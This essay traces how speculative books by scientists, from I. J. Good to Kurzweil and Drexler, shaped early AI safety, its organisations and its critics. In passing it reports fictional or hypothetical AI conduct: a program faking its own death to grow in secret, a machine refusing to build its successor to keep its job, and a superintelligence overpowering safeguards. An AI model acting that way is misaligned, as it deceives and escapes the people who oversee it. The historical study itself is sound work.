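# How speculative books by scientists shaped the early research agenda of AI safety

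## The books, their authors and the field that read them

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including human extinction. Organised work on it is recent. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. "Early AI safety" here means the work done from 2000 to 2014, the year Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*.

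In 2000 a computer could beat the world chess champion, but no program could hold a sensible conversation on a topic of the user's choosing, and nothing resembled the machines that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind closely enough to experiment on. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, calls most thought about AI safety before 2000 "extremely speculative" and describes the work before 2014 as largely theoretical. Early AI safety still had a research agenda, meaning a set of questions that a field treats as worth its time and money. The questions were specific, such as what a program would do once it could improve its own design, and whether its makers could confine it. No experiment had suggested these questions, and many of them came from books.

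The books belong to a genre with no settled name, which can be called scientist-written futurism. It consists of non-fiction books, and the essays that circulated with them, in which people trained in science or engineering speculate about far-reaching future technology.

Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking the Enigma cipher, was one of the first scientists whose speculative writing mattered for AI. In December 1958 he lectured at IBM on perceptrons, simple artificial neural networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would form new concepts without precise programming. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good spent sixteen pages on neurons, coding schemes and theorems that Rosenblatt had since withdrawn. Then, in two paragraphs on the last page before the references, he remarked that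 a machine good enough to design a better one would set off an "explosion". He wrote that the result might be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1964; printed in 1965) called this the "intelligence explosion". Most of that paper is also about something else, a theory of how groups of neurons store and recall meaning. A third paper, *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), suggested that someone start an association to deal with the dangers. The other main works came later, and most are longer.

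| Author | Profession | Work | Year | Idea it supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | Mathematician and statistician | Three papers on perceptrons, ultraintelligent machines and the social effects of computers | 1959, 1965, 1970 | Machines that design better machines |
| Gerard O'Neill | Physicist | *The High Frontier* | 1977 | Large settlements in open space |
| Eric Drexler | Engineer | *Engines of Creation* | 1986 | Manufacturing by molecular machines, and its dangers |
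| John Barrow and Frank Tipler | Cosmologist; mathematical physicist | *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* | 1986 | Intelligence spreading through the universe |
| Hans Moravec | Roboticist | *Mind Children* | 1988 | Robots as humanity's heirs; minds moved into computers |
| Vernor Vinge | Mathematician and novelist | *The Coming Technological Singularity* (essay) | 1993 | A point beyond which human forecasting fails |
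| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | 1999 | Dated forecasts from the growth of computing power |
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor | *The Singularity Is Near* | 2005 | A merger of human and machine intelligence, with a date |

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from these works. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain in enough detail to run its processes on a computer. Molecular nanotechnology, as Drexler proposed it, is manufacturing by machines that place molecules precisely and can copy themselves. Grey goo is the accident in which such machines escape and consume living matter.

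The readers added their own terms. SIAI originally aimed to build a seed AI, a hypothetical first program able to improve its own design. Yudkowsky wanted the result to be a Friendly AI, an advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The size of that potential depends on the cosmic endowment, the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle reach and use.

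### Between fiction and research

The historian Patrick McCray has studied the people who wrote this way. In *California Dreamin'* (2012), he coined the word "visioneer" for technologists who imagined a society remade by some new technology and also did detailed engineering studies of it, which separated them from armchair futurists. They asked whether the technology was possible, and rarely whether it would make money or whether anyone needed it.

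O'Neill is a good example of the method. In 1969 he asked a seminar of Princeton undergraduates whether the surface of a planet was the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. Lifting people and materials off even a small planet such as Mars takes a lot of energy, so O'Neill considered building settlements in space and worked through the structures, energy supply, ecology and cost. He estimated that the first colony would cost about $30 billion, compared with roughly $25 billion for the Apollo programme. McCray adds that this estimate relied on several optimistic assumptions, including NASA's own cost projections.

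Drexler called the method exploratory engineering and set out rules for it. The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, quotes Drexler's description of its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law". The rules are in an appendix to Drexler's 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, and *Nanotechnology Now* prints an extract from it. An author should immediately reject any device that would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Drexler also adopted a stricter rule, which excludes any device that needs materials stronger than those that accepted physical models describe. The remaining designs are supposed to set a lower bound on what future engineers could achieve, without predicting that they will achieve it.

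Writers in this genre argue from known science about physical limits and describe engineering that nobody can yet carry out, so they have no experiment to test their claims. They differ from novelists, who can ignore those limits if the story needs it, and from ordinary researchers, who have to build or measure what they describe.

The rules leave out a great deal, including dates, because physical law doesn't determine when a machine will be built. Good guessed in the IBM lecture that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which would have put it before the end of the 1980s. The rules also fit machine intelligence rather badly, because engineers can look up the strength of a material but have no comparable table for intelligence. Good's explosion follows largely from a definition (a machine better than people at every intellectual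 activity is better at designing machines). Good said only that it seemed "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would take a machine from human ability to far beyond it. Early AI safety seems to have borrowed most heavily from the part of the genre least constrained by physics. Tipler had the opposite problem, because cosmologists could check his prediction that civilisations could extract an infinite number of computations from a collapsing universe. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, reports that current cosmology has the universe expanding forever.

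A scientist's name on a speculation was also weak evidence for it. In 1962 Good, Alan James Mayne and the biologist John Maynard Smith edited *The Scientist Speculates: An Anthology of Partly-Baked Ideas*. According to *I. J. Good corner* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the contributors included the physicist Eugene Wigner, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the novelists Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, and twenty of the articles were on extrasensory perception. Good noted that other experimenters could not yet readily repeat the extrasensory perception results, and said he was including the chapter on them "with some trepidation".

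A generation later, Minsky wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, which Drexler (2006) reprints in *Engines of Creation 2.0*. He praised Drexler's thinking as technically sound, but noted that the most successful technological forecasts had come from science-fiction writers, perhaps because they paid equal attention to the pressures and choices that would arise in their societies. He compared long-range prediction to building a very tall and slender tower of reasoning.

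Fiction writers and satirists had several of the field's ideas first. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) compiled a timeline that starts in 1863 with the novelist Samuel Butler, whose *Darwin among the Machines* warned that people were creating their own successors and recommended destroying every machine. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill every human but one. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines are ordered to serve people and guard them from harm, and do so by interfering in everything and lobotomising anyone who resists. Muehlhauser connects that story with what Bostrom later called perverse instantiation, where a machine fulfils its instructions in a way its makers did not want. In 1977 Thomas Ryan published a novel about a program that improves itself, seeks resources and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

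Good found it curious that the point about an intelligence explosion was made "so seldom outside of science fiction", and added that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. Scientists had also speculated about such ideas earlier. J. D. Bernal wrote about space colonies and bionic implants in 1929, and Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably outstrip people before long and that we should expect them to take control. Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas had grown and changed over decades as people passed them on. The writers in the table passed them on too, often with numbers attached, but did not always invent them.

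### What counts as influence

That history makes it easy to see influence where there was none. People can reach the same idea independently, and Muehlhauser justified the work of compiling the timeline partly by saying it would help estimate how often they do. A resemblance between an old book and a later research paper is therefore not enough to show influence. Such a claim needs a citation, evidence from someone in early AI safety that they had read the book, or an institution that its author and the later researchers shared.

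Most of the works in the table easily meet this requirement. In the year he founded FHI, Bostrom published a history that cites Good, Vinge, Drexler, Moravec and Kurzweil within a few pages. Hanson, a regular in the online circles where such readers met in the 1990s, called *Engines of Creation* Drexler's most famous book and *Nanosystems* his best. According to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, Drexler and others founded the institute as *Engines of Creation* came out, to research and advance the book's theme. McCray calls such groups "textual communities", whose members shared a canon of writings about the future, referred to it in newsletters and e-mail, and built their social networks around it.

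The evidence for Barrow and Tipler is weaker. Bostrom discusses Tipler's later book, from 1994, and adds that its ideas have not caught on among transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human capacities. This shows that Bostrom read Tipler, but not that he read *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*.

The test excludes Good's 1970 proposal for an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. The proposed association sounds very like SIAI, which Yudkowsky founded thirty years later. But Muehlhauser's quotation of the proposal in 2012 is too late to show that anyone had it in mind in 2000, and no earlier record has yet turned up.

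Even a good citation is limited evidence of influence, so tracing an idea requires checking which part of a text a reader took up, as well as whether they read it. When Bostrom quoted Good's best-known sentence in 2005, he stopped at the "last invention that man need ever make" and left out the condition that follows, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Bostrom wrote at length about control elsewhere, so the omission reveals little about his own views.

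### Productive and distorting framings

A framing, or way of posing a problem, is productive if it led to questions that researchers could work on and whose answers bear on existing AI systems. It is distorting if it drew effort, money or urgency toward something that later evidence did not support, or away from something it did support.

The astronomer Martin Rees doubted that the wilder books deserved much credit. He placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden and colleagues, who report the remark, think Rees's scepticism was reasonable, since Vinge and Kurzweil had neither a formal framework nor observations to support their large claims. But they also quote Turing, who held that conjectures do no harm so long as the writer distinguishes them from proved facts, and that they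 matter "since they suggest useful lines of research".

The standard used here for a productive framing is close to Turing's, but adds that the framing must bear on existing systems. This excludes questions that occupy capable researchers for years but have no bearing on any machine that anyone builds. It also means that a verdict can change, because an idea that led nowhere useful in 2005 may apply to systems that engineers built later. The framing should then get credit even if its author expected a quite different sort of machine.

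Distortion is harder to establish, particularly when it draws people away from a topic. Money spent on a dead end leaves accounts and publications behind, while research that nobody did leaves almost no record. Claims about neglect therefore usually have to rely on comparisons with what others were working on at the time, and they deserve less confidence.

*Engines of Creation* both stimulated and distorted work in Drexler's own field, nanotechnology. By Drexler's account, the book inspired a generation of students to enter the field, and researchers who already worked on thin coatings and small particles found that interest in their work multiplied when they called it nanotechnology. The book also described self-replicating assemblers. Films and video games portrayed these as swarms that eat the world, and the organisers of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, who did not want the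 association, kept molecular manufacturing out of their programme. Drexler writes that the subject was taboo in the United States for about a decade.

He has a stake in the question, and he blames a misreading of the book. Even if he is right, the misreading still affected what scientists could get funding to study. A framing can distort through how readers interpret it, whatever its author meant, so any judgement has to consider how the book was used as well as what it says.

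## How the ideas passed from books into research organisations

Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, as his book *Engines of Creation* appeared, and offered the book's readers newsletters and meetings. Over the next two decades, people who knew such books well set up four more organisations. The last two, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), became the main centres of early AI safety research.

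| Organisation | Founded | Founders | Links to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | 1986 | Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson | Drexler later worked at FHI |
| Extropy Institute | 1991 or 1992 | Max More, Tom Morrow | Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg wrote to its mailing list |
| World Transhumanist Association | 1998 | Nick Bostrom, David Pearce | More and Sandberg contributed to its founding FAQ |
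| SIAI | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Foresight's blog publicised Yudkowsky's plan for a seed AI |
| FHI | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | Sandberg worked there and wrote its final report |

### From a book to a mailing list

The Foresight Institute held a symposium at MIT in January 1987 and its first research conference in Palo Alto in October 1989. The conference brought together scientists working on protein design, molecular modelling and the positioning of single atoms. A 1992 meeting was for a wider public of entrepreneurs, investors, students and policymakers. People who pledged five years of support became Senior Associates and could attend small annual gatherings. In 1996 two entrepreneurs, James Von Ehr and Marc Arnold, funded a $250,000 prize for the first team to build both a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device. Nobody had won it twenty years later, but within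 a decade of publication a popular science book had led to an organisation with paying members and donors.

Foresight was interested in AI from the start because Drexler expected machines to do much of the engineering design that nanotechnology would need. The first post on the institute's blog, launched in May 2000, announced a new version of Yudkowsky's paper *Coding a Transhuman AI*, on how to build a seed AI. Yudkowsky founded SIAI the same year.

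The writer Ed Regis had already portrayed the authors as a single circle. His *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990) is a comic but fairly affectionate book about Drexler, Moravec, O'Neill, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the rocket builder Robert Truax and several promoters of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Bostrom, however, writes in his history that the groups promoting space colonies, cryonics or longer lives in the 1970s and 1980s were often isolated from one another and had no common worldview. Both accounts could be right, since Regis visited all these people and some of the unity may come from his putting them in one book.

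Bostrom credits the Extropy Institute with bringing them together. More, who had moved to California from Britain, and Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988. The institute followed in 1992 according to Bostrom, though other accounts say 1991. It ran conferences, but Bostrom thinks its e-mail list may have mattered most, and says that many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. He names Hanson, Sandberg and the programmer Hal Finney among the more thoughtful regulars. He says the quality of the posts varied widely, but thinks the best discussions were well ahead of anything in print on the implications of future technology.

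Bostrom had described extropianism as transhumanism plus something like anarcho-capitalism, and More had corrected him. In his reply of 31 October 1997, Bostrom apologised and asked whether a hypothetical person could be an extropian if they supported a worldwide dictatorship because they believed nothing else was likely to prevent "a nanotechnological disaster ending life on earth". He was testing a definition and did not say he held this view himself. He could mention such a disaster without explaining it because everyone on the list knew the idea. His example also raised the question of how much coercion such a danger would justify, which researchers on existential risk still debate.

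### From the list to Oxford

A few months later Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian philosopher, founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted an organisation that people of any politics could join. They also wanted a form of transhumanism that academics could respect, without the "cultishness" some critics saw in the earlier gatherings. More than fifty people commented on drafts of the association's FAQ. Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, was one of the main contributors.

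FHI took the move toward respectability further. It belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty and to the James Martin 21st Century School, a university body for research on long-term problems. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) complained that people often treated humanity's future as a topic for idle speculation, although their assumptions about it affected public policy, and he called for more realistic thinking. Several people from the old circle worked at FHI or visited it. Sandberg became a researcher, Hanson was a research associate, and Drexler eventually joined too. In 2019, 33 years after *Engines of Creation*, FHI published Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report on AI.

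Participants wrote most of this history. Bostrom's article covers organisations that he founded or belonged to, and Foresight wrote its account for its own anniversary. Sandberg (2024) calls his report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an epitaph for the institute and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. Participants are reliable on who founded what and who knew whom, but less so on how much any of it mattered. They also have little reason to look for people who came to the same concerns in other ways.

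SIAI had no university backing, and its purpose changed with its founder's views. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes a move from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI, and says the new organisations of 2000 to 2012 had "close connections with transhumanism". Large donations came later. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* records that Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, to distribute as research grants. The donation, made in 2015, was forty times the sum that Foresight's donors had put up for their prize. By then the field had a set of research questions to fund, many of them written by people from the reading circle.

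### What the readers remember

Founding dates and membership lists show that people could have influenced one another. Readers' own accounts are better evidence that a book changed what they thought, although people tend to make such stories neater in hindsight.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, gives one of the fullest accounts of such a book's influence. He read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at the age of nine. Pournelle, a science-fiction writer who had worked in aerospace, was answering environmentalists who predicted that the Earth would soon run out of resources. Yudkowsky came to see history as a conflict between scientists and engineers, who had raised everyone's standard of living, and opponents who had resisted vaccination, anaesthetics and the steam engine. He also came to believe that anyone who said technology had risks as well as benefits probably wanted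 easy applause, or wanted to regulate the technology out of existence. He says he grew up "allergized" to the idea that technology has risks as well as benefits, which is roughly the idea on which AI safety was later founded.

Other technophiles changed his mind, by accident. In 1997 or 1998 he joined a debate about whether people could defend themselves against weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. Some participants thought defence would be easy and talked of unassailable walls of diamond. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could yet secure a computer network, and that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon. By the end of the argument he had noticed for the first time that intelligent life from Earth might not survive. (He decided that AI should therefore come first, and hurried.)

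Pournelle also warned repeatedly that the rules change once people leave the Earth, and that someone who seals a pressure suit carelessly just once will die. Yudkowsky remembers reading this, but it did not seem important to him because in the novels such deaths happened to minor characters. He explicitly blames his own selective reading rather than Pournelle. So even in this documented case, with the book, the reader and the reader's age all on record, only part of the book influenced him.

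Readers also argued with the authors. The Canadian magazine Maisonneuve (2010) reports that Yudkowsky used to challenge Kurzweil from the audience at futurist meetings by asking whether the Singularity would be good or bad and what people could do about it, and that Kurzweil had no answer. On SL4, the mailing list he ran, Yudkowsky complained that Kurzweil was using the word to mean the continuation of ordinary progress. In Yudkowsky's own version, the Singularity could be frightening, and people had to intervene to make it go well. He accepted much of the genre's subject matter but rejected Kurzweil's inevitability, which would have left a safety organisation with nothing to do.

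Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, which became one of the leading AI laboratories, in 2010. In an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he said of his long-standing forecast for human-level AI that he "first formed those beliefs around 2001", after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He added that DeepMind, which he called the first company to pursue artificial general intelligence, had always had a safety group. The interview is good evidence that Kurzweil shaped Legg's expectations about timing, but Legg did not say that Kurzweil gave him his concern for safety.

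The evidence that such a book influenced Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a friend's memory. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) quotes a November 2026 *New York Times* profile in which the friend, Colin Heckman, recalls talking with Amodei one night at Princeton in 2007. According to Heckman, Amodei had just read *The Singularity Is Near* and told him that machines might surpass the human brain within their lifetimes. Amodei declined to be interviewed for the profile.

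Émile Torres, a critic who quotes this passage, read the same book at about the same time. Torres was appalled at first, particularly by Kurzweil's estimate in the earlier *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that a planet at our stage has only "a better than even chance" of surviving. Torres was then won over by the argument that nobody could stop the technology, and about ten years later worked as a research assistant on Kurzweil's next book, but now rejects that argument. The readers of Kurzweil's books thus included a founder of DeepMind, the head of Anthropic and one of the fiercest opponents of both companies' aims. The books convinced all three that the subject was enormously important, but evidently didn't settle what anyone should do about it.

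### Doubt from outside

Many established scientists had a low opinion of these authors, and Rees's remark about the visionary fringe, in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, was typical. In a note from that July on the website Fourmilab (2003), a reader objected that Rees called Kurzweil a "guru" and even Dyson a "futurist", while he introduced people he approved of by their achievements.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge names Martin Rees as a co-founder in *Sunday Times interview Martin Rees*, which also reports his view that human ingenuity threatens civilisation far more than asteroids do. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) wrote that concerns about advanced AI were rising on the agenda "and rightly". He thought that people who disagreed about AI differed over the speed of its progress but mostly agreed on its direction.

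Rees may not have changed his mind very much. He could think Kurzweil's dates absurd and still expect machines to overtake people eventually. His doubt in 2003 counts against the forecasts and the quasi-religious tone, but probably has little bearing on whether the underlying problem deserved study. He is also an exception to the account so far, because he came to existential risk as an astronomer worried about science in general, apparently without any influence from the mailing lists.

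### The TESCREAL criticism

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Torres used this history to criticise the field. In 2024 they argued that seven overlapping ideologies, which they abbreviate as TESCREAL, lie behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence and much of AI safety: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) restates the argument and builds on it. On this account, the bundle descends from the early twentieth-century eugenics movement and keeps its ideas about IQ. Its adherents imagine a technology that could bring either utopia or apocalypse, and the fear of apocalypse gives them a reason to build it before anyone else does.

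The claim of overlapping membership is correct, and Bostrom himself published much of the evidence for it in 2005. Transhumanism's link to eugenics is well supported. Bostrom says the biologist Julian Huxley, later president of Britain's Eugenics Society, was apparently the first to use the word "transhumanism", in 1927. Bostrom also treats as important J. B. S. Haldane's 1923 essay *Daedalus*, in which Haldane expected genetics to make people taller, healthier and smarter. The link to eugenics is much weaker for the ideas that AI safety borrowed. Good arrived at the intelligence explosion in a lecture about artificial neurons, Drexler started from protein engineering, and neither argument needs a premise about human heredity.

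Yudkowsky's own testimony partly supports the charge about motives, since he responded to one technological danger by hurrying to build another technology. It is harder to establish from a reading list whether the same fear drives today's companies.

Treating the seven ideologies as one doctrine also hides disagreements among their proponents. Torres writes that longtermism is "just libertarian (Extropian) transhumanism plus space expansionism" on a utilitarian foundation. Yet Bostrom and More were already disputing in 1997 whether extropians had to be libertarians, and the sociologist James Hughes defended a social-democratic transhumanism in 2004. Yudkowsky disagreed with Kurzweil about whether the future needed any steering at all. Torres counts Amodei as a TESCREAList, but according to 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese report on the same profile, Amodei has said publicly that he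 is not an effective altruist and only shares some of the ideas. His denial is weak evidence against the label, since people can absorb ideas from a movement they never join. Torres, who is founding an institute to oppose these ideologies, also has a stake in the question.

Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, made a related case in *More Everything Forever* (2025), which opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for immortality and a future far better than mansions with robotic servants. In a review titled *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) calls "AI" and "transhumanist" new terms for older ambitions, and compares the believers to the alchemists on whom the emperor Rudolf II wasted his realm's money. Bostrom had used the comparison earlier. His history of transhumanism begins with the search for immortality, and notes that the alchemists failed to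 achieve it but invented some useful dyes and improved metallurgy. Alchemy had useful by-products even though its aim was hopeless, so the comparison leaves open which parts of AI safety are useful in the same way.

The dispute revived in autumn 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball was dismayed that journalists had asked so little about where such claims came from. The article's subtitle calls the danger "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Ball argues that the industry has framed the debate, and that critics should challenge that framing before they dispute the probabilities.

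That reverses the order of events. Good wrote about extermination in 1959, and SIAI was working a decade before DeepMind was founded. The story passed from books to non-profits and only then to companies, some of whose founders had read the books. Ball is more convincing when he says that the companies drew on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and now profit from the awe these inspire.

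The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the forecasts themselves, and a reader can assess that dispute without knowing what anybody read in 1997. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had challenged him to a public debate for money, but Pinker declined because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) starts from the scenario's ending, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and from Alexander's estimate that the chance of human extinction by AI is between one in five and one in three.

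### What an idea's origin can show

Critics of Gebru, Torres and Becker usually reply that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Whether a machine can design a better machine does not depend on Good's motives or on what the people who quoted him believed about cryonics. Burden and colleagues make a similar point about the early speculation, which they say "set the stage" for later academic work. This reply seems right to me, though incomplete.

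 The reply is weaker when the evidence for a claim is mainly that knowledgeable people believe it.

Much of the news coverage in autumn 2026 relied on that kind of evidence. According to Ball, the prevailing assumption is that the people who make the technology must know best. If several of them took their expectations from the same author, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements. Legg and Amodei both read Kurzweil before they ran laboratories. Geoffrey Hinton, who called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable", came to the question through decades of research on neural networks, so his opinion adds more to theirs than another Kurzweil reader's would.

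A field's intellectual origins can also help explain which questions it asked. In a comment under his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky said he had noticed the danger of engineered plagues only after that of nanotechnology, and that neither nuclear weapons nor robotic weapons had seemed likely to him to kill everyone. Someone who came to the subject from epidemiology would probably have noticed the dangers in a different order.

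Silva and Oduro tried to measure what the field still leaves out. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none made it a central topic. Direct harms to society were mentioned in 11 per cent of safety papers, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

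Part of that contrast comes from the method. The classifier had to give each paper a single main class, and ethics was defined to include discrimination, while safety covered misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore count as ethics almost automatically. This problem has less effect on another of their findings, that only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. The division between the two fields is real, but papers from the 2020s cannot show that books from the 1980s caused it.

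Government regulation is a better case for the genealogical method because readers left accounts of their attitudes toward it. Yudkowsky has described how he learned to despise solemn committees on the risks of technology, and how any step toward caution felt like joining them. Bostrom noted in 1997 that members of the extropians list had scolded someone for reopening the argument about libertarianism. Yet Drexler had included proposals for managing dangerous technology in *Engines of Creation*, such as sealed laboratories, assemblers that could make only approved products, and an open international consortium to reduce the suspicion that leads to arms races. Readers who had learned to distrust regulators could easily pass over those chapters.

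## The intelligence explosion and research on self-improving AI

The intelligence explosion probably affected research more directly than any other idea in these books, because SIAI began as an attempt to cause one. In the 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. The first such machine would be a better designer than the people who made it, so it could design a machine better than itself. Its successor would be a better designer still, and Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

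### The premise Good left out

Most of this holds up if anyone can build the first machine at all, but to get an explosion, Good needed a further premise, that the returns to design effort do not fall too fast. Neither of the two papers states it. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor scores 150, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 200. The gains could also stay the same size while each took ten times as long as the last.

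The philosopher David Chalmers later made explicit what he called the proportionality thesis. According to this thesis, as quoted in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), an increase in the intelligence of certain systems yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

In the 1959 version of the argument, Good imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was capable enough to start designing better ones. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near this threshold, or "critical size", so people would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He concluded that researchers should work on simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

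John von Neumann had used similar terms ten years earlier, in 1949 lectures quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. He described a critical size below which machines that build machines produce only simpler ones, and above which the process can become explosive. He was talking about complexity, though, and did not mention intelligence. Good's lecture cites von Neumann, but for work on getting reliable behaviour out of unreliable parts. The similar wording suggests that Good may have taken the idea from him, but does not show that he did.

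By 1965, Good had encountered some objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good took this as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the possibility of an explosion. He also recalled a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its job, and he answered that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Neither answer addresses the returns on further investment, about which Good offered little more than a guess about doubling the cost, with no data to support it.

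### Vinge and the origin of the extinction warning

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's paragraph in full, including the condition that the machine be docile. He also argued that once minds greater than ours drive progress, they will create still more intelligent minds, and do so faster each time. He called this event the Singularity because existing models of the future would stop working there. He described other routes to it besides AI. Large computer networks might "wake up", biologists might improve the human brain, and people might work so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman. He thought this kind of partnership was probably an easier route than AI alone.

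Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong, which Good had not done. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work needed for further progress. Computers would become very powerful, but there would be no runaway improvement. This gave people a way to check the premise missing from Good's argument, that progress continues only while automation keeps up with the difficulty of design work.

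Butler warned of extinction in 1863, and Good remarked on extermination in 1959. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) mistakenly places "the true origin" of the warning in an essay that Vinge published in 1983.

In the 1983 passage, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints from the magazine *Omni* in its *Singularity* entry, Vinge writes that we will soon create intelligences greater than our own and that the world will then pass beyond our understanding. He then discusses the trouble this causes novelists, who cannot set a story more than a century ahead unless they put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. The passage does not mention machines killing people. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He named physical extinction as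 one possibility in 1993, in the same essay in which he credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway.

The error affects how the warning sounds. A reader who traces it to a novelist's column about plots may find it easier to dismiss than one who traces it to a statistician lecturing at IBM. (Klainerman, who is a mathematician, does cite Good's 1965 paper, but only for the remark about the last invention.)

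### From an industry to a single program

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) turned the argument into a project to build a seed AI, which would start out less intelligent than a person, redesign itself, and then use the intelligence it had gained to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky set a target date of 2010, preferably 2005, because he wanted to finish before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology.

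His first plan for building it relied on commercial adoption. He thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget, so volunteers would develop the basic architecture as open-source software, as they had with Linux. The early versions would be programming tools that found bugs and made software cheaper to write. He regarded source code as AI's natural domain because people have no part of the brain that evolved for reading it. Companies would adopt the tools to save money, and the industry that grew up around them would improve the AI. A non-profit institute would pay for the prototype, starting with one or two full-time developers and growing to perhaps a couple of dozen staff once it had a major sponsor.

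Yudkowsky dropped most of this within months. In a note added after he founded SIAI in July 2000, he wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute did not plan to develop in the open. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He cited no working prototype, but wrote that his improved understanding of seed AI suggested the job might need fewer resources than he had thought.

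The safety research followed from the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) took as his default scenario a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent in an "ultrarapid takeoff" and develops nanotechnology as fast as physics allows. The first such AI would potentially have almost absolute physical power. Safeguards that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs might work for a while but would then fail completely.

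So Yudkowsky concentrated on the design of the AI's goals. He considered teaching it which actions are friendly a comparatively small part of the task. He was more interested in building an AI that wants to learn what is friendly, keeps that goal as it rewrites itself, and can recover from the mistakes he thought its programmers were nearly certain to make. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice by Yudkowsky that Foresight published, lists the institute's subjects of analysis as seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity.

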